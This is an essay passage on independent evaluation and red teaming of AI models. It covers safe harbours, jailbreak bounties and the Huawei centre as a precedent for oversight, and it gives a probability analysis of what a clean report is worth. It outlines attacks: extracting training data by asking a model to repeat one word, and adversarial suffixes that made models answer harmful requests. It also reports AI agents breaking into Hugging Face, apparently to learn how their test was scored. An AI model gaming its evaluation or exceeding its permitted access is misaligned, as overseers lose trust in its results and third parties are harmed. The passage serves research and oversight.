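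In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) propose that developers offer researchers two protections. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows the developer's rules on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, since a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who can no longer reach the model. To address the objection that criminals would call themselves researchers, they suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, or that developers could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend.

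Developers have adopted parts of this. In August 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen thought existing safe harbours might still be too weak to stop legal fears from deterring research. The EU code goes further. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they give access to after release, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing users' data. A signatory can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it protects only people the developer has already selected, so someone like Southen would still be exposed.

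Developers also pay for certain attacks. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Participants in both programmes had to apply or be invited, and OpenAI's had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such programmes help developers fix their products, but when participants can't publish, the public learns little about how well the safeguards work.

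A test of a public product can prove that a failure happens, but not how often it happens across all users, and it doesn't cover models that the developer uses only internally. The developer may also change the product without notice, so a researcher who repeats the test a month later may get a different result.

### Reporting flaws

Black-box testing can occasionally reveal some of what a developer keeps secret. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually produced other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers confirmed this by finding the same passages in a large collection of web text. They extracted more than 10,000 training examples for about $200. They told OpenAI on 30 August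 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

The attack proved that particular passages were in the training data, but it couldn't show what else was there. The researchers could confirm a copy only if they had the original, so they wouldn't have recognised any private documents in the output.

Waiting before publication is normal in computer security, where it is called coordinated disclosure. It works less well for AI, because one flaw may affect several companies' models and a harmful pattern of behaviour may not count as a security problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, reporting programmes that cover more than security, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer it affects. A relative of someone with chatbot-related delusions could then file one report without guessing which department or company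 should receive it.

Some official channels for reporting incidents already exist. Signatories of the EU code agree to make it easier for users and others to report serious incidents. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional, so a well-documented report from a user could go unread.

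### Open-weight models as substitutes

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights for anyone to download. Researchers can examine its internals, train it further and run it as often as they can afford. The developer can't watch or change the model during the study, and other people can repeat the work on exactly the same model years later. The lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, for example, needed this kind of access.

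Open-weight models are useful for developing methods and for showing that something *can* happen in a language model. If brief further training removes the safeguards from several open models, reviewers have good reason to ask whether the same is true of a closed one. But the closed model may have been trained differently, and it is usually deployed with filters and monitors that the open ones lack. The strongest open-weight models are also less capable than the strongest closed ones, so failing to find a dangerous ability in them is only weak evidence that frontier models lack it.

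*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) tested how well attacks developed on open-weight models work on closed ones. Zou and colleagues used the open models' internals to calculate strings of apparently meaningless characters that made those models answer harmful requests, then added the same strings to requests to closed models. The attack worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time, but on Claude 2 only about 2 per cent of the time. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the open models alone, and the researchers found it only because they could also send requests to the closed ones.

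## Weighing findings when reviewers have seen different things

By the end of a review, the people who took part may know very different things. An evaluator inside the company may have read its logs, an outside researcher may have attacked the public product, and a user's family may have a folder of saved conversations. They can't simply pool what they know, because evaluators inside the company have usually promised to keep much of what they learn secret.

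Extending that promise to a large group is risky. If each person who sees a confidential file has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with five readers and about 40 per cent with 50. A developer that has to show everyone the same material will therefore show less to a large panel than to a small one. The large panel would bring more kinds of knowledge but have less evidence to apply it to. Organisers can reduce this trade-off by giving members different levels of access, but some members then have to judge findings without seeing the evidence.

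### A small group that investigates and a wide group that questions it

A few people with deep access can write a report that a much larger group then questions. Britain tried something similar with Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for telephone networks. In 2010, under an arrangement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre to look for security weaknesses in its products. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. They held the company's source code, the human-readable form of its software. From 2014, an oversight board supervised the centre and reported on it every year.

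The arrangement did produce findings unwelcome to Huawei. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported underlying defects in how Huawei developed software, and could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Huawei had little to gain from its own centre reporting such defects, so this finding deserves more weight than a favourable one would.

Three years earlier, however, the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) had advised that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Bad engineering habits usually develop over time, so some of the defects probably existed in 2016. Members of the public who read that conclusion lacked the source code they needed to challenge it.

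A wide group can't repeat the investigators' tests, but it can ask what those tests would have missed. In a review of an AI company, a union might ask whether the monitoring logs covered contractors as well as staff. A patients' group might ask whether the test conversations were as long as real ones. The investigators should have to answer each serious question, so they need to be able to go back and check. METR and Redwood Research went back during their investigation at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had planned two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report.

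The wide group also needs its own evidence, or it will tend to ask only about what the report mentions. Relatedly, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter treats embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

### Representatives who see confidential material

An affected group can also send someone it trusts to read the secret evidence. The Huawei board is a partial precedent for this too. Its members included government officials, a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and senior people from the British telecoms industry, whose networks used Huawei's equipment. The board took evidence on the causes of Huawei's software problems and judged the company's plans for fixing them inadequate. Network operators also helped decide which products the centre would examine.

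Some operators had no seat on the board, which published technical details in 2019 partly to help them understand their own risks. Ordinary phone users had no representative on the board. The centre also had to set its priorities so that no single operator could dominate the programme for commercial reasons. A representative of one group of chatbot users might similarly steer a review towards that group's problem.

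Vetting narrows the choice of representatives. At the Huawei centre, clearance typically took six months, and in 2018 the requirements ruled out a significant number of potential recruits. Those rules applied to staff with access to the source code, and a lighter check might be enough for someone who reads selected findings. But if vetting a representative took six months, the developer might have replaced the model by then.

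Representatives may also be unable to explain their conclusions to the people they represent. Suppose a nurses' union sends a member to read the incident logs of a hospital chatbot. The nurse comes back satisfied but can't share the reasons, so colleagues can't tell whether the evidence was good or the company was just persuasive. It would help to agree beforehand which questions the nurse will ask and which answers can safely be shared, such as "the logs support this", "they contradict it" or "I didn't see enough to tell". The union could also send two people and have them answer separately.

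The representative should be someone who does the work. Meisch and colleagues note that, according to some theorists, any attempt to capture tacit knowledge distorts it. A nurse might notice an odd log entry that a union lawyer would miss, even with a good briefing note.

### Publishing methods and limits when the evidence stays secret

If nobody outside the small group can see the evidence, reviewers can still publish how they worked and what they couldn't do. For example, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) discloses that a contractual matter had in practice limited which products the National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that led on technical security, could choose to examine. The board thought the agency should make that choice freely. Readers therefore know that the agency might otherwise have chosen different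 products.

In 2019, 2020 and 2021 the board decided it didn't need a confidential annex, so its public reports contained its full analysis. All the members, including Huawei's executive, agreed on the text. Their agreement makes the criticism of Huawei more convincing, but readers can't tell whether any member wanted it to be stronger.

A phrase like "limited assurance" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the reviewers found a danger or that they couldn't see enough to rule one out. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) repeated the phrase but added that British networks were not necessarily more vulnerable than a year before. An AI evaluator should say which it means.

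Publishing a problem doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. In 2019 the board reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's issues, and in 2020 it reported limited progress. By 2021 Huawei had made sustained progress on particular faults, but the board saw no overall improvement in quality. The board also had no input into the government's 2020 policy decisions.

### What a clean report is worth

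An invented example shows how access and publication affect what readers learn. Of 100 models, 20 have a serious problem, so before review each model has a 20 per cent chance of having one. Reviewers never raise false alarms, so all 80 sound models get clean reports, as do any faulty models whose problems never reach the public.

| Review (illustrative) | Problems the public hears about | Clean reports | Chance of a problem despite a clean report |
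|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 30% of problems and publishes them all | 6 of 20 | 80 + 14 = 94 | 14 ÷ 94, about 15% |
| Detects 80% and publishes them all | 16 of 20 | 80 + 4 = 84 | 4 ÷ 84, about 5% |
| Detects 80% but publishes only half of them | 8 of 20 | 80 + 12 = 92 | 12 ÷ 92, about 13% |

Raising the detection rate from 30 to 80 per cent, perhaps by giving reviewers deeper access, lowers the remaining chance of a problem from 15 to 5 per cent. If the developer can keep half of the findings out of the report, that chance rises to 13 per cent, which cancels about four-fifths of the gain. Readers learn of a problem only if the reviewers find it and the finding stays in the report, and the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, not much higher than the 0.3 for the weaker review. If fewer than three in eight findings stayed in the report, readers would learn less from the deeper review than from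 the weaker one.

If *p* is the starting chance of a problem, *d* the chance that reviewers detect it and *q* the chance that a detected problem is published, the chance of a problem after a clean report is *p*(1 − *dq*) ÷ (1 − *pdq*). This is the chance that a problem exists, whereas the 3/*n* bound is an upper limit on how often a failure occurs.

The calculation assumes that a report looks clean once the developer has removed the finding. If the developer could only block the whole report, and everyone knew the review had taken place, readers would notice that the eight blocked reports were missing. There would still be a 5 per cent chance of a problem behind a clean report. A missing report would be a warning but not proof, because a nervous company might block some harmless reports too. If it blocked one in ten harmless reports, roughly half of the missing reports would involve a serious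 problem.

A visible veto can therefore mislead readers less than undisclosed editing, though it still hides what the problem is. Unpublished findings have some value because the developer may fix the problem privately, but readers can't count on a fix unless someone independent has checked it.

The starting figure should also account for which models get reviewed. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings. If so, unreviewed models are riskier than average, and clean reports on the others provide no reassurance about them.

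### Why access is not evidence

The American think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* on 24 September 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI promised employee-like access. The article is about how to ensure that the results are useful now that companies have made such commitments. The distinction in its title is sound. Access lets a reviewer gather evidence, but the reviewer still has to run a test that would probably come out differently if the developer's claim were false.

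For example, an evaluator might have a desk and a company laptop for three months but spend the time reading the developer's own summaries. If those summaries would look the same whether or not the model had a serious problem, the detection rate is close to zero. A clean report would then leave the chance of a problem at about 20 per cent.

The Huawei centre had a subtler version of this problem. Its staff had the source code, but telephone networks run a binary, the machine-readable version built from that code. According to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, the authorities wanted the centre to show routinely that the installed binary matched the one it could build itself. Without that check, even a perfect examination of the source code might not apply to the software in use. Similarly, an AI evaluator needs evidence that people are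 using the checkpoint it tested, with the same filters and instructions.

Access is still worth demanding, because evaluators often can't tell which test to run until they have seen how a system works. But when a company announces that it has given evaluators access, people shouldn't change their estimate of the risk much until the evaluators report what they tested and found.

### A procedure for readers without access

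Readers outside a review can roughly estimate how much its conclusion should change their minds by asking six questions. The table applies these questions to one conclusion from METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI, that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test.

| Question | In this case | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | It concerns the agents' motive, which is harder to establish than their actions | Lowers it |
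| Who looked? | Specialists in AI safety, with AI agents doing much of the analysis | Mixed, since the AI agents were often unreliable |
| What could they see? | Transcripts of the agents' work, and staff who could explain the data | Raises it |
| What did they ask for, and what did they not get? | They asked for and got more transcripts, but couldn't query the main model or directly examine the infrastructure data | Lowers it, because they couldn't rerun the episode with the scoring changed |
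| Who could edit the report? | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | Lowers it somewhat, though the report explains how much the redactions matter |
| Do independent reviewers agree? | METR and Redwood worked together, so this is one finding | Leaves it unchanged |

Given these answers, the conclusion about motive is plausible but fairly tentative. A second team would add more if it could rerun the episode than if it only read the same transcripts.

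Apollo Research proposes designing embedded evaluations to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims. If evaluators did this, readers could more easily identify each claim and compare it with the finding about it.

Agreement between reviewers is valuable only if they could have failed independently. In the invented example, a second review with the same 80 per cent detection rate and mistakes unrelated to the first's would lower the remaining chance of a problem from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

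Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the leading evaluators are closely connected. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. METR and Transluce are both in OpenAI's pilot. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman adds that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, can't stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluator's current findings. He also says the standard's employment check misses pending job offers.

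These connections are a reason to give agreement between connected evaluators less weight than agreement between independent ones. They don't show that anyone softened a finding, and METR has published unflattering findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest having an evaluator's non-embedded staff periodically review the embedded team's findings. That would help if the team had become too friendly with its hosts, but it wouldn't help with shared funders or assumptions.

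### When an insider, an evaluator and an affected group disagree

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot reliably directs people in crisis to human help. An evaluator runs 1,000 test conversations, and the chatbot directs the user to help in 98 per cent of them. An engineer at the company says that the safeguard becomes less reliable in long conversations. A families' group has 40 reports of people whom the chatbot never directed to anyone.

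The evaluator might put the chance that the product has a serious fault at 10 per cent, the engineer at 60 and the families at 95. The average, 55 per cent, doesn't match anyone's evidence. It would also change if a second evaluator joined the panel, even one who had only read the first one's report. In Cumbria, an average of the scientists' and the farmers' forecasts for the fenced sheep would have been worse than the farmers' own.

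It is better to record what each party observed, including the chatbot version, the dates, the kind of user and the length of the conversations. The evaluator, the families and the engineer may all be right. If the evaluator's test conversations lasted ten messages and the families' relatives had talked to the chatbot for hours, the engineer's remark would explain the difference, and the next step would be to test long conversations.

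If the evaluator had already tested long conversations and found no fault, the reviewers would have to find out why the families and the engineer reported one. The families' accounts might concern an older version, the engineer might be describing a fault that the company has since repaired, or the chatbot might have recognised the test. The reviewers should ask for whichever record would distinguish between these explanations, such as a random sample of long conversations from the current version.

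An evaluator who hasn't heard of a problem doesn't necessarily contradict an insider who has. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Reviewers should therefore check whether the evaluator looked in the place the insider described. If not, the evaluator's findings neither confirm nor refute the insider's account.

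The parties may also agree that the failure rate is 2 per cent but disagree about whether that is acceptable. The report should then give the rate as a finding and present the two judgements separately, so that whoever makes the decision knows it involves a choice about values.

Some factual disagreements will remain because nobody outside the developer can see the record that would settle them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. Readers would also need to know what each party had seen and which record would settle the matter. If the developer refuses to provide even counts or an anonymised sample from that record, readers have less reason to accept its version, because it could have helped to settle the question.
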